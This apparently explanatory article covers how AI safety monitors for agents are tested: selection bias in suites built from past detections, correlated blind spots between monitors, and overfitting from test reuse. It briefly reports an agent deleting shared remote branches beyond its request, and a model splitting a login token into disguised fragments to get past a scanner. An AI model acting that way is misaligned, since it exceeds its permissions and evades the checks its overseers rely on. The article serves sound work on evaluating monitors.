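# Evaluating safety monitors with test suites built from their own past detections

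## How safety monitors work and how their test suites grow

A safety monitor is a model, a classifier or a simple rule that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags those that may be harmful. Developers of large AI models run monitors on conversations with the public, for instance to catch people seeking help with biological weapons. Increasingly, they also run them on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Because monitors make mistakes, the teams that run them test each new version on a suite of stored cases with known right answers. Teams often add a case after the monitor flags something and a person confirms that the flag was right. Suites built this way are useful, but their scores are easy to misread because the monitor's past flags determined which cases were included.

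### From an agent's action to a test case

Some monitors judge an action before it runs and can block it. Offline monitors review actions afterward by reading the transcript, a record of what the agent was asked and what it did. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes how AI companies use offline monitors on their own agents. A separate model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do.

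Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of a blocking monitor for the company's coding agent, draws several examples from an internal log of incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", branches being parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and deleting remote branches is hard to undo. For testing purposes, this counts as a failure because it is an instance of the unwanted behaviour that the monitor exists to catch, whether or not anyone notices it.

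A safety monitor's detections are limited first by its coverage, the share of the agents' activity that it reviews. In the offline pipeline that Anthropic described in its February 2026 risk report, the monitor (itself a Claude model) ran on at least a tenth of code edits and shell commands for more than 90% of employees. The true coverage was higher because the monitor judged the earlier actions in a session along with the latest one, but it could not detect a failure in a session it never sampled.

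If the monitor did read the session, it might flag the deletion, and that flag would be one of about 10,000 in an ordinary week. A flag is only a suspicion. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a similar system OpenAI runs on its customers' agents, warns developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review and doesn't prove that the agent went against its instructions.

Ten thousand suspected cases a week were too many for people to read, so a second Claude model discarded the common kinds of false alarm. Programmers delete branches all the time, so this model could easily have discarded the episode. If it hadn't, a tool would have summarised the episode, and a researcher would have read the summary and perhaps the full transcript. The researcher read about 20 full transcripts a week.

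Since February, the number of flagged transcripts has grown faster than the number people read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, puts Anthropic's more recent figures at roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. That is one in 2,000, compared with about one in 500 in February. The monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the company's most-used internal platform must handle between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week.

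The human reviewer decides whether the suspicion was right. For the deleted branches, the reviewer must decide whether "clean up old branches" authorised the agent to remove them from a server that other people use. If the reviewer decides that it did not, the failure becomes an incident, which is a failure that someone has noticed and confirmed. If harm is continuing, the reviewer also has to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case disclosed by OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

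Turning the incident into a test takes little work. The team stores the user's request and the agent's commands as the input and records the correct verdict, "flag". From then on, the team runs every candidate version of the monitor on the stored incidents and counts how many it still flags.

A detection channel is a route by which someone learns of a failure, and the monitor is one of several. Employees watch their own agents. Members of the public press the thumbs-down button, write emails or post on social media when a Claude model does something strange, and Anthropic lists all three in the February report as ways it hears of such behaviour. Outside researchers deliberately look for failures. A suite can include cases from any of these channels, and how many come from each matters a great deal.

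### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Three numbers describe how well a monitor sorts failures from harmless activity. Suppose agents produce 100,000 transcripts in a week, 100 of which contain a failure.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 cases, 100 of which are failures, and flags 80 of the failures and 999 of the harmless cases. Its recall, the share of failures it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are failures, is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 1%.

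Harmless transcripts outnumber failures by about a thousand to one, so a monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in a hundred still produces a queue in which more than nine flags out of ten are false alarms. A real pipeline therefore needs a filter between the monitor and the reviewer, but the filter can also discard real failures. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one stopped and brings that down to 0.4%, but on a set of real cases it also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

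Every stage can lose failures, so the pipeline's recall can be lower than the first model's. If the filter in the invented week wrongly discarded eight of the 80 caught failures, only 72 would reach a person. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitor flags staged attacks without reporting how often those attacks get through the later filters to human review.

A team can learn only some of the numbers in the table from its daily work. Someone who read all 1,079 flagged transcripts would know the precision exactly. They would also have a good estimate of the false positive rate, because the total number of transcripts is known and nearly all of them are harmless. But they couldn't estimate recall without knowing how many failures the monitor missed, and those 20 failures are among the 98,921 unflagged transcripts that no one has a particular reason to open.

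### Why teams build tests out of incidents

The practice comes from software engineering, where a programmer who fixes a bug also writes a test that would have caught it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, applies the practice to agents. According to the guide, 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start, though teams put off writing tests because they think they need hundreds. A small sample is enough early in development because each change to the system tends to have a large effect. For a product already in use, Anthropic recommends turning user complaints from the bug tracker and support queue into test cases, so that the suite reflects how people actually use the product.

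Incidents make good test material because they really happened, so their plausibility isn't in question, and they have already been investigated. They also come with a label, since a reviewer has decided that the behaviour was wrong, but that label is worth checking. The guide's standard for a good task is that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict, and the deleted branches might not meet it. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its auto mode classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, which two human reviewers could also disagree about.

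The strongest reason is that faults come back, since a change that fixes one problem can reopen another without anyone noticing. Partly for this reason, the guide separates regression tests from capability tests. Regression tests check whether the agent still handles everything it used to handle. They should pass nearly every time, so a drop in the score means that something has broken. Capability tests measure what the agent can do. They should start with a low pass rate, on tasks the agent struggles with, so that the team has something to improve. Once the agent has mastered a set of capability tasks, they can "graduate" into the regression suite. A suite on which the agent scores 100% can still detect regressions, but it can't measure further improvement.

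OpenAI has also built tests from past incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work unattended for long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. For example, when a scanner blocked it from using a login token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at the moment of use. OpenAI paused access, wrote what it calls incident-derived evaluations from the failures it had observed, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. This is evidence that incidents are useful material for development, though OpenAI gives no figures.

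OpenAI also built a new monitor and tested it by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. Replaying a situation is a less controlled test than using a stored transcript, because the model may act differently the second time.

### When the thing under test found the cases

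Anthropic's guide to testing agents assumes that whoever finds a failure is separate from the system that failed. For example, when a user complains that the agent booked the wrong flight, the complaint becomes a test that the current agent fails. The suite therefore starts as a list of things the agent gets wrong, and a rising score means that it now gets some of them right.

For a monitor, the counterpart of the agent's wrongly booked flight is a failure that the monitor missed. A missed failure produces no flag, review or incident unless another detection channel picks it up, so the failures in the monitor's own queue are the ones it caught. If the team in the invented week turned its 80 caught failures into a suite and ran the same monitor over them, the monitor would score 80 out of 80, provided that it always gives the same verdict on the same text. Its recall would still be 80%. In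 the guide's terms, such a suite is a regression suite from its first day, not a capability test. It is fine to have one, but it is a mistake to quote its score as recall.

The guide's advice on balance runs into a similar problem. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests produce one-sided systems. If a team only tests whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. For its own web search feature, the company wrote some cases that needed a search (the weather) and some that didn't (who founded Apple). A monitor's suite likewise needs harmless cases, or a monitor that flagged everything would get full marks. But the easiest harmless cases to collect are the false alarms in the queue, all of which the monitor flagged. If the unchanged monitor were tested on the 999 false alarms from the invented week, it would show a false positive rate of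 100%, against a true rate of 1%. This is easy to fix because ordinary harmless transcripts are plentiful, whereas missed failures are much harder to find. Anthropic measured auto mode's false positive rate on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents.

Real suites seldom consist only of a monitor's own past detections, as the invented one does. Anthropic's set of real dangerous actions for auto mode has 52 cases, which came from sessions where an employee refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterwards. Anthropic does not say how many came from each source. Cases that employees caught on their own can include ones that a monitor would miss, so they are more useful for measuring recall, but people have blind spots too. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which proves little if employees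 notice only the obvious cases. The guide similarly describes user feedback in general as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems. Both companies also test their offline monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm that a misaligned agent might do. These do not depend on past detection, but the people who construct them have to guess what real failures will look like.

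Anthropic used the same small set of 52 incidents to develop the classifier and to measure the miss rate it published for auto mode. It used them to tune the classifier's first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. Performance got worse when the classifier also read the agent's own messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic plans to keep adding cases.

A monitor's score on an incident-built suite, a set of test cases made from past incidents, can differ from the share of new failures it would catch because of three errors, each of which can occur without the others. Selection bias arises because a failure must be detected before it can enter the suite, and often the monitor being tested is what detected it. Adaptive overfitting arises when a team keeps choosing changes by their effect on the same stored cases, so the score rises without the monitor getting better at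 anything else. Distribution shift arises when the failures change, as they did when OpenAI's long-running model began working around barriers at which earlier models had stopped.

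## What a suite of caught failures measures

When a team runs version 2 of its monitor on a suite of failures that version 1 caught, the score estimates how likely version 2 is to flag a failure that version 1 flagged. The team usually wants to know how likely version 2 is to flag a failure whether or not version 1 flagged it. These two probabilities can differ greatly because the suite contains none of the failures that version 1 missed. We assume for now that new failures resemble old ones and that nobody tuned version 2 on the suite, in order to isolate the effect of selection bias.

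### The size of the error

Let r be the recall of version 1. Let a be the retention of version 2, which is the share of version 1's catches that it still flags, and let b be the share of version 1's misses that version 2 flags. With probability r, a new failure is one that version 1 would catch, and version 2 flags such failures at rate a. With probability 1 − r, it is one that version 1 would miss, and version 2 flags those at rate b. Therefore:

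true recall of version 2 = ra + (1 − r)b

The suite score estimates only a. Subtracting the true recall from it gives the suite's error:

a − [ra + (1 − r)b] = (1 − r)(a − b)

Suppose agents commit 100 failures and version 1 catches 60 of them, so its recall, r, is 0.6. Version 2 still catches 57 of those 60, along with 8 of the 40 that version 1 missed. The team is also considering a rival monitor, built differently, which catches 48 of the 60 and 27 of the 40.

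| | Of the 60 that version 1 caught | Of the 40 that version 1 missed | Suite score | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 57 | 8 | 95% | 65% |
| Rival | 48 | 27 | 80% | 75% |

For version 2, a is 0.95 and b is 0.2, so the suite overstates recall by 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 percentage points. The error for the rival is only five points. A team that relied on the suite would choose version 2 and miss ten more failures in every hundred than it would with the rival.

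The ranking reverses because the suite leaves out the failures that version 1 missed. The rival's recall is 15 points lower than version 1's on the 60% of failures that version 1 caught, which lowers its overall recall by nine points. Its recall is 47.5 points higher on the other 40%, which adds 19 points. This reversal happens more easily when version 1's recall is lower.

Collecting more incidents of the same kind would not correct the estimate. For 57 out of 60, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 98%. With 6,000 cases and the same retention rate, the interval would narrow to within one percentage point of 95%, but the true recall would still be 65%.

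The error is zero if version 1 missed nothing, or if a equals b, meaning that version 2 does equally well on version 1's catches and misses. If b is larger than a, the error changes sign and the suite understates recall. This might happen if a team designed version 2 specifically to fill version 1's gaps. If version 2 flagged only 30 of the 60 failures that version 1 caught but 36 of the 40 that it missed, it would score 50% on the suite, with a true recall of 66%.

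### Why monitors tend to miss the same failures

In general, we should expect a to exceed b because some failures are hard for almost any monitor to spot. Suppose half of all failures are easy, so that an old monitor and a new one each miss 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 70%. Suppose also that, within each half, the two monitors' misses are independent. Both monitors have a recall of 60%. But three-quarters of the old monitor's catches are easy failures, so the new monitor scores 75% on a suite made from those catches, while it catches only 37.5% of the failures the old monitor missed.

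Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for programs written independently to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their model to AI systems that check one another's work. The chance that two systems both fail on a case is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the cases that are hard for one system are also hard for the other. If both failure rates rise with a shared difficulty, the covariance can't be negative.

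The same covariance determines the suite's error. Both monitors miss a share (1 − r)(1 − b) of all failures. Subtracting the share that independence would predict leaves r(1 − r)(a − b), which is r times the suite's error. In the example with easy and hard failures, both monitors miss 25% of failures, while independence predicts 16%. Dividing the nine-point excess by r = 0.6 gives the suite's error of 15 points, the difference between its score of 75% and the true recall of 60%.

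Researchers can measure whether separately built systems fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write a missile-launch decision program from a specification used in a 1986 experiment with human programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and ran the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The 1986 experiment had found the same pattern in people's programs.

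The evidence for monitors is more direct. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested several gates that check an AI agent's proposed action before it runs. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 actions that a gate should block. If a referral to a human counts as a catch, two of the judges each missed 59 of these actions. They had 29 misses in common, compared with about six expected if their misses were independent.

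By Yang's counts, a test suite built from one judge's 501 catches would have overstated the other judge's recall. The other judge flagged 471 of those cases, so it would have scored 94%, but its true recall was 89.5% because it caught only about half of what the first judge missed. The error is just 4.5 points because the first judge missed so little.

The rule layer missed 75 of the 560 actions. One judge missed 59, only seven of which the rule layer also missed. A suite built from the rule layer's catches would have put that judge's recall at 89.3%, slightly below its true recall of 89.5%. Text-matching rules and language models seem to miss different things. But the developers had tuned or patched the rules on most of this material. On an outside set of cases for which nobody had written rules, the rule layer missed more than half, and its misses overlapped considerably more with the judges'.

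The error grows when the monitor that supplied the cases has low recall. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, studied 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. WildGuard, a published classifier for such requests, caught 167 of the soft versions. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, caught 99. Both classifiers missed 166. Qwen3Guard would have scored about 53% on a suite of WildGuard's catches, but its recall on all 344 was 29%. Karne tested seven monitors, and 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Karne's explanation is that the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they all struggle with the same politely worded requests.

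Two versions of one monitor usually have more in common than any of these pairs, because they often share a base model, instructions and training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, and that this tendency is stronger when the models are related or accurate. This does not measure how often both models are wrong at once, but it suggests that a newer, better model from the same family will not necessarily have different blind spots.

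Deliberate variety can have the opposite effect. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the 1985 model to programs developed by different methods and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely. The covariance can in principle be negative, though *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this as unlikely in practice. For a monitor, a negative covariance means that b exceeds a and the suite understates recall.

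If the team plans to keep version 1 running and add a second monitor beside it, retention hardly matters. Together they catch a share r + (1 − r)b of failures, so in the running example adding version 2 would raise the total from 60 to 68, and adding the rival would raise it to 87. Yang found that a monitor's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it would add to another monitor. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals now counted as misses, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A suite of version 1's catches contains no information about b, so it can't help with this choice.

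### What flagged cases can settle

Studying the flagged cases does not reveal b either. A team that reviews its whole queue can calculate the monitor's precision but not its recall. In the invented week of 100,000 transcripts, the queue would be the same whether the unflagged transcripts contained 0, 20 or 5,000 failures. With 80 confirmed failures and 98,921 transcripts unread, recall could be anything from 0.08% to 100%.

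Outside evidence about version 1's recall narrows the range for version 2. If the team knows that r is 0.6 and has measured retention at 95%, then version 2 catches at least 57 of every 100 failures and at most 97, depending on how many it catches of the 40 that version 1 missed. The range for the rival is 48 to 88. These ranges overlap, so the team still can't tell which monitor is better. Both ranges have a width of 1 − r, the share of failures that version 1 missed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies the same kind of bound, developed by the economist Charles Manski, to public databases of AI incidents, where the range widens with the share of incidents that went unreported.

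Ranking the monitors is easier than measuring their recall. The team can run version 2 and the rival on the original traffic and review everything each one flags, including cases that version 1 did not flag. It would confirm 65 failures for version 2 and 75 for the rival, which is enough to rank them correctly without knowing that there were 100 failures in total.

Sometimes the monitors have run on different traffic. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) gives a formula for medical trials that can be adapted to this case. To compare version 2 with version 1, the team runs each on the other's confirmed catches. Version 2 flags 57 of version 1's 60 catches (95%), and version 1 flags 57 of version 2's 65 (about 88%). Dividing 95 by 88 gives about 1.08, which is the ratio of their recalls, 65 to 60. The usual suite score is only the numerator,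 95%. For the rival, the two scores are 80% and 64%, and the ratio is 1.25.

The formula assumes that both sets of catches come from the same mix of failures and that reviewers apply the same standard to both. It can't give absolute recall, because failures that both monitors missed appear in neither set. Medical researchers have studied the same omission, which is known as verification bias. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes how cases that both screening tests miss can drop out of a trial's count, and *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* shows that incomplete checking can reverse the ranking of two tests.

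### The selective labels problem

Research on bail decisions describes the general form of this problem. Whether a defendant returns to court can be observed only if a judge releases them before trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that this makes it hard to test an algorithm meant to improve on the judge, because the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. The judge's past decisions determined which cases have labels, much as version 1's flags determined which failures became incidents.

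D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting for a small-loans company. When loan officers had approved an applicant the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when they had refused an applicant the model would have accepted, there was no loan to check. D'Amour also explains a 2025 result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that past decisions give only a range for how an untried system compares with the current decision-makers. With one group of officers, the width of that range is proportional to the share of applicants whom they refused but the new system would accept.

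Lakkaraju and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. The algorithm detains more of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers then compare the outcomes. A monitoring team could similarly lower its monitor's threshold for a while, review everything it flags, and use the confirmed failures to test stricter monitors. The suite would then come from a monitor with a higher r, which would reduce the error. The obstacle is that people would have to review more transcripts, and they already read very few of the flagged ones.

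Giving extra weight to the kinds of failure that version 1 seldom caught can correct the suite only if every failure had some chance of entering it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition rarely holds, because experts decide some kinds of case the same way every time. A monitor that always classifies the same text the same way is perfectly consistent in this sense. If it misses a whole category of failure, the suite has no examples of that category to weight.

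Even when every kind of failure is present, the weights must account for everything that affected which cases version 1 flagged. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only by assuming both conditions, and otherwise derives bounds for certain ways of scoring errors. The second assumption is more plausible for an automated monitor than for a judge, because a team can store everything its monitor reads, while a judge may notice a defendant's manner in court without recording it. The decisions of the human reviewers who confirm flags are harder to account for.

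Monitoring teams have one advantage over researchers who study bail. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but an unflagged transcript still exists and someone can read it. For many failures, getting the missing label takes work but is possible, so audits of unflagged activity can estimate what the suite can't.

### Suites built from misses

Some teams do the opposite and build a suite from the failures their monitor missed. Version 1 scores zero on such a suite, provided that its verdicts don't vary. A successor scores b, which understates its recall by r(a − b). In the running example, version 2 would score 20% on a suite of the 40 misses, 45 points below its true recall. The rival would score 67.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. This suite ranks the two monitors correctly, but a suite of misses may not in other cases, because it doesn't penalize a successor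 for missing failures that version 1 caught.

Real suites often mix both kinds. If a fraction w of the cases are failures that version 1 caught, and the rest are typical of the ones it missed, the score differs from true recall by (w − r)(a − b). The score equals true recall when w equals r, meaning that caught and missed failures appear in their natural proportions. Adding a few user-reported misses to a large suite of catches makes the score more accurate but doesn't make it an estimate of recall. This is why Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions is hard to interpret without a breakdown by source.

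Researchers in language processing have a longer record of building tests from misses, because they kept running out of questions that models found hard. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write questions that a current model would get wrong, each asking whether one passage of text implied another. They ran three rounds, adding each round's questions to the training data for a stronger model that people tried to fool in the next. From the second round, they switched at random between several trained models so that writers would not just exploit one model's quirks. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, made this a continuing process for several kinds of task.

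Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, compared different models on such tests. On the questions from the second and third rounds, most models did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-large, the type of model the question writers had been trying to fool, did markedly worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy on other data, so it was not the exact model the writers had fooled, but it was still at a disadvantage. A newer version of a monitor would probably inherit some of this disadvantage too.

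They also ran a larger experiment that used one model at a time to remove the easy questions from existing tests, then ranked 18 models on the remaining questions. The rankings changed depending on which model had done the filtering, and a model nearly always fell several places on the test it had filtered itself. Stronger filtering models also left more questions where human annotators disagreed about the right answer. A suite of a monitor's misses could likewise contain an unusual number of borderline cases, such as the deleted branches, where the monitor's verdict may not have been a mistake.

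Collecting misses is most useful for improving the monitor, but once the team has tuned the monitor on them, the score on those cases becomes a less reliable estimate of recall on new failures. Suppose the team finds all 40 failures that version 1 missed and adjusts version 2 until it flags 38 of them. Version 2 still flags 57 of the 60 that version 1 caught, so it now flags 95 of the 100 known failures. The suite has the right proportions of caught and missed cases, so selection bias is no longer the problem. But the suite, which previously understated the monitor's recall, may now overstate it through adaptive overfitting, because the 38 catches may reflect features of those particular cases. Recall on new failures could be anywhere from little better than the old 65% to about 95%.

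Phang and colleagues summarise mixed results from training on questions written to fool a model. Several groups found that this training improved performance on other such questions but worsened it on material from other sources, while another group found better results after many rounds.

Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly, and tested it on requests that were not in the training set. Recall on indirectly worded harmful requests that the language model would answer rose from 24% to 98%. But the monitor had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests, up from 0.6%. Training on harmless requests in the same three wordings lowered that rate to 1.1% and recall to 89%. Average recall on 24 outside benchmarks rose from 44% before training to 55%.

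The choice of harmless cases also matters. When Karne added 1,350 harmless requests chosen because they resembled harmful ones, the gain on outside benchmarks disappeared. The monitor had apparently learned to discount a style of phrasing that real attackers also use. The false alarms in a monitor's queue also resemble harmful cases, so a team that trains on them could run into the same problem.

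### Testing retention

A suite of caught failures is a valid test of retention, which is what a regression suite is for. If version 2 misses three of the 60 failures that version 1 caught, the team has three real incidents to examine before release and can tell that something got worse without knowing r or b. The retention estimate applies only to failures that both the monitor and the reviewers caught. If the reviewers mostly read flags that looked severe, the estimate describes retention of severe failures.

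The right comparison for version 2 is a fresh run of version 1, because some monitors give different verdicts when run again on the same text. Karne ran the monitor gpt-oss-safeguard several times at a fixed threshold and found that its verdict changed between runs on 17 to 25% of requests. A monitor that unstable would miss some of its own past catches on a second run even if it hadn't changed.

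The score estimates recall well when a and b are close, as with the judge tested on the rule layer's catches. The suite alone isn't enough to tell whether they are close, but a second detector or an audit may help. The error is also small when version 1 missed few failures. If an audit shows that version 1 catches at least 95% of failures, a suite of its catches can overstate version 2's recall by at most five points, whatever b is.

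## The theory of reusing a test set

Adaptive overfitting can make a suite's score misleading even when there is no selection bias. Suppose for now that the incidents are a random sample of all the AI system's failures. A monitor's score on the suite is then a fair estimate of its recall, provided that the team chose the monitor without knowing how it did on those cases. Once the team uses earlier scores to write later versions, the score may no longer be a fair estimate. Adaptive data analysis, a field between statistics and computer science, studies how much accuracy such estimates lose and how to limit the loss.

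### Monitors fixed in advance

Take one monitor and draw n failures at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the score can fall far from the true recall:

P(score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

With 100 incidents, the right-hand side reaches 5% when ε is about 0.136, so the score lies within 13.6 points of recall at least 95% of the time. This bound is conservative because the inequality holds for any recall. If the recall is 70%, the score will usually be within nine points of it.

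Now suppose the team has k monitors and wrote them all before anyone drew the sample. The chance that at least one score is badly off can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances:

P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²)

A large k requires only modestly more cases, because n is in the exponent. To be 95% confident that every monitor's score is within ten percentage points of its recall, the team needs 185 incidents for one monitor, 450 for 200 monitors and 876 for a million.

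This bound covers the best-scoring monitor too, but it doesn't make the best score a good estimate of that monitor's recall. Suppose a team writes 200 variants of a monitor's prompt, each with a true recall of exactly 70%, and tests them all on the same 100 incidents. If the variants' errors are independent, each has roughly one chance in 220 of scoring 82% or more, and the best of the 200 will score about 82% on average. A team that ships the best-scoring variant and quotes its score would overstate its recall by about 12 points, because the variant would catch only about 70 of 100 fresh incidents.

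Real variants share most of their wording, so they tend to get the same cases right by chance, which reduces the error. If the correlation between any two variants' scores is 0.75, the best of the 200 will score about 76%. The error also shrinks when some variants really are better, because part of the winner's lead is then real. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites several earlier demonstrations that using the same cases to choose a model and report its score inflates the score, and describes the practice as common.

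### Letting scores guide the next version

Teams rarely write 200 variants in advance. They try one, look at the score, keep what helped and write the next. The fifth version therefore depends on which failures happened to be in the suite, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it. The bound for k monitors doesn't apply directly either, because k would have to count every monitor the team might have written under any sample, not just the ones it wrote.

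*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions, where entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attack uses only those scores. The entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, discards every set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each question. Each remaining set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

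On a test of 100 questions with 200 random submissions, the luckiest single submission would score about 64%. The surviving submissions would average about 54%, but their majority vote would score about 78%, even though its accuracy on new questions would still be 50%. In general, the error from this attack grows with √(k/n), while the error from picking the best of k fixed entries grows only with √(log(k)/n). Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 answers, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score was strongly inflated, but accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

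A monitoring team can follow similar steps without meaning to, by testing many small edits to a prompt, keeping each one that raises the score and merging them into the next version. If most of the edits have no real effect, their chance gains add up in the merged prompt's score.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated version of this process accepts worthless changes. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. The process used the same 2,000 test cases over 200 rounds to choose which changes to keep, and the researchers checked each accepted change on 50,000 cases that the process never used. In 30 runs, the rule "keep the best change if it raises the score" accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no improvement or made the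 program worse. With 10,000 test cases instead of 2,000, the rule still made 71 such mistakes.

The final scores were much less misleading than the individual decisions. With 2,000 test cases, the program improved by about seven points, and scores on the reused cases overstated the improvement by only 0.43 points. A monitoring suite may have a hundred cases or fewer, so the errors in both the final scores and the individual decisions could be larger.

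Sun and colleagues attribute false promotions to luck among the candidates in one round, luck across many rounds, and new candidates written in response to earlier results. Standard corrections for multiple tests handle both kinds of luck. They don't cover the third cause, because they are valid only if nobody used the test cases to design the candidates.

### Thresholdout

One way to limit this feedback is to put a program between the team and the test cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed such a program and called it Thresholdout. The team divides its cases into a training set, which it may study freely, and a holdout, which only Thresholdout can read. For each new version of the monitor, the program does the following:

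1. It computes the version's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between the two with a threshold, such as four points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training score. The team knew that number already, so it learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the noisy threshold, it returns the holdout score with fresh noise added. It also draws new noise for the threshold and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
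5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A version that scores 90% in training and 88% on the holdout would normally get the answer "90%". One that scores 95% in training and 80% on the holdout might get "81%", and the team would know that its latest changes had fitted the training cases too closely.

The noise hides the influence of any single holdout case. Swapping one case for another would barely change the probability of each possible answer. This property is called differential privacy, and computer scientists developed it to protect individuals in databases. A monitor written in response to such answers can't depend much on any one case, so it can't fit the peculiarities of the holdout. Each answer still reveals a little, so there is a budget. For a holdout of n random cases, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the team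 overfits its training set grows more slowly than n².

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random data. They generated a training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples each, giving every example 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a simple vote. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on this data, but the vote scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst accessed the holdout through Thresholdout instead, the overfitting disappeared and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate to within about four points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier from them while using Thresholdout.

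The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. The formula in the main theorem requires about 15 million holdout cases to test 200 versions to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Giving every version its own fresh sample would take 90,000 cases in total. Dwork and colleagues say that they did not intend the settings in the proof for direct use, and they ran their experiment with less noise. Thresholdout is a sensible precaution for a suite of a few hundred incidents, but its theorem gives no usable guarantee at that size.

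### Releasing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, reveals less because it reports only the best score so far, rather than every entry's score. If a new entry beats the previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Suppose the margin is five points and the best score so far is 70%. A version that scores 73% gets "70%", and its developers can't tell whether it scored 73% or 40%. A version that scores 76% gets "75%".

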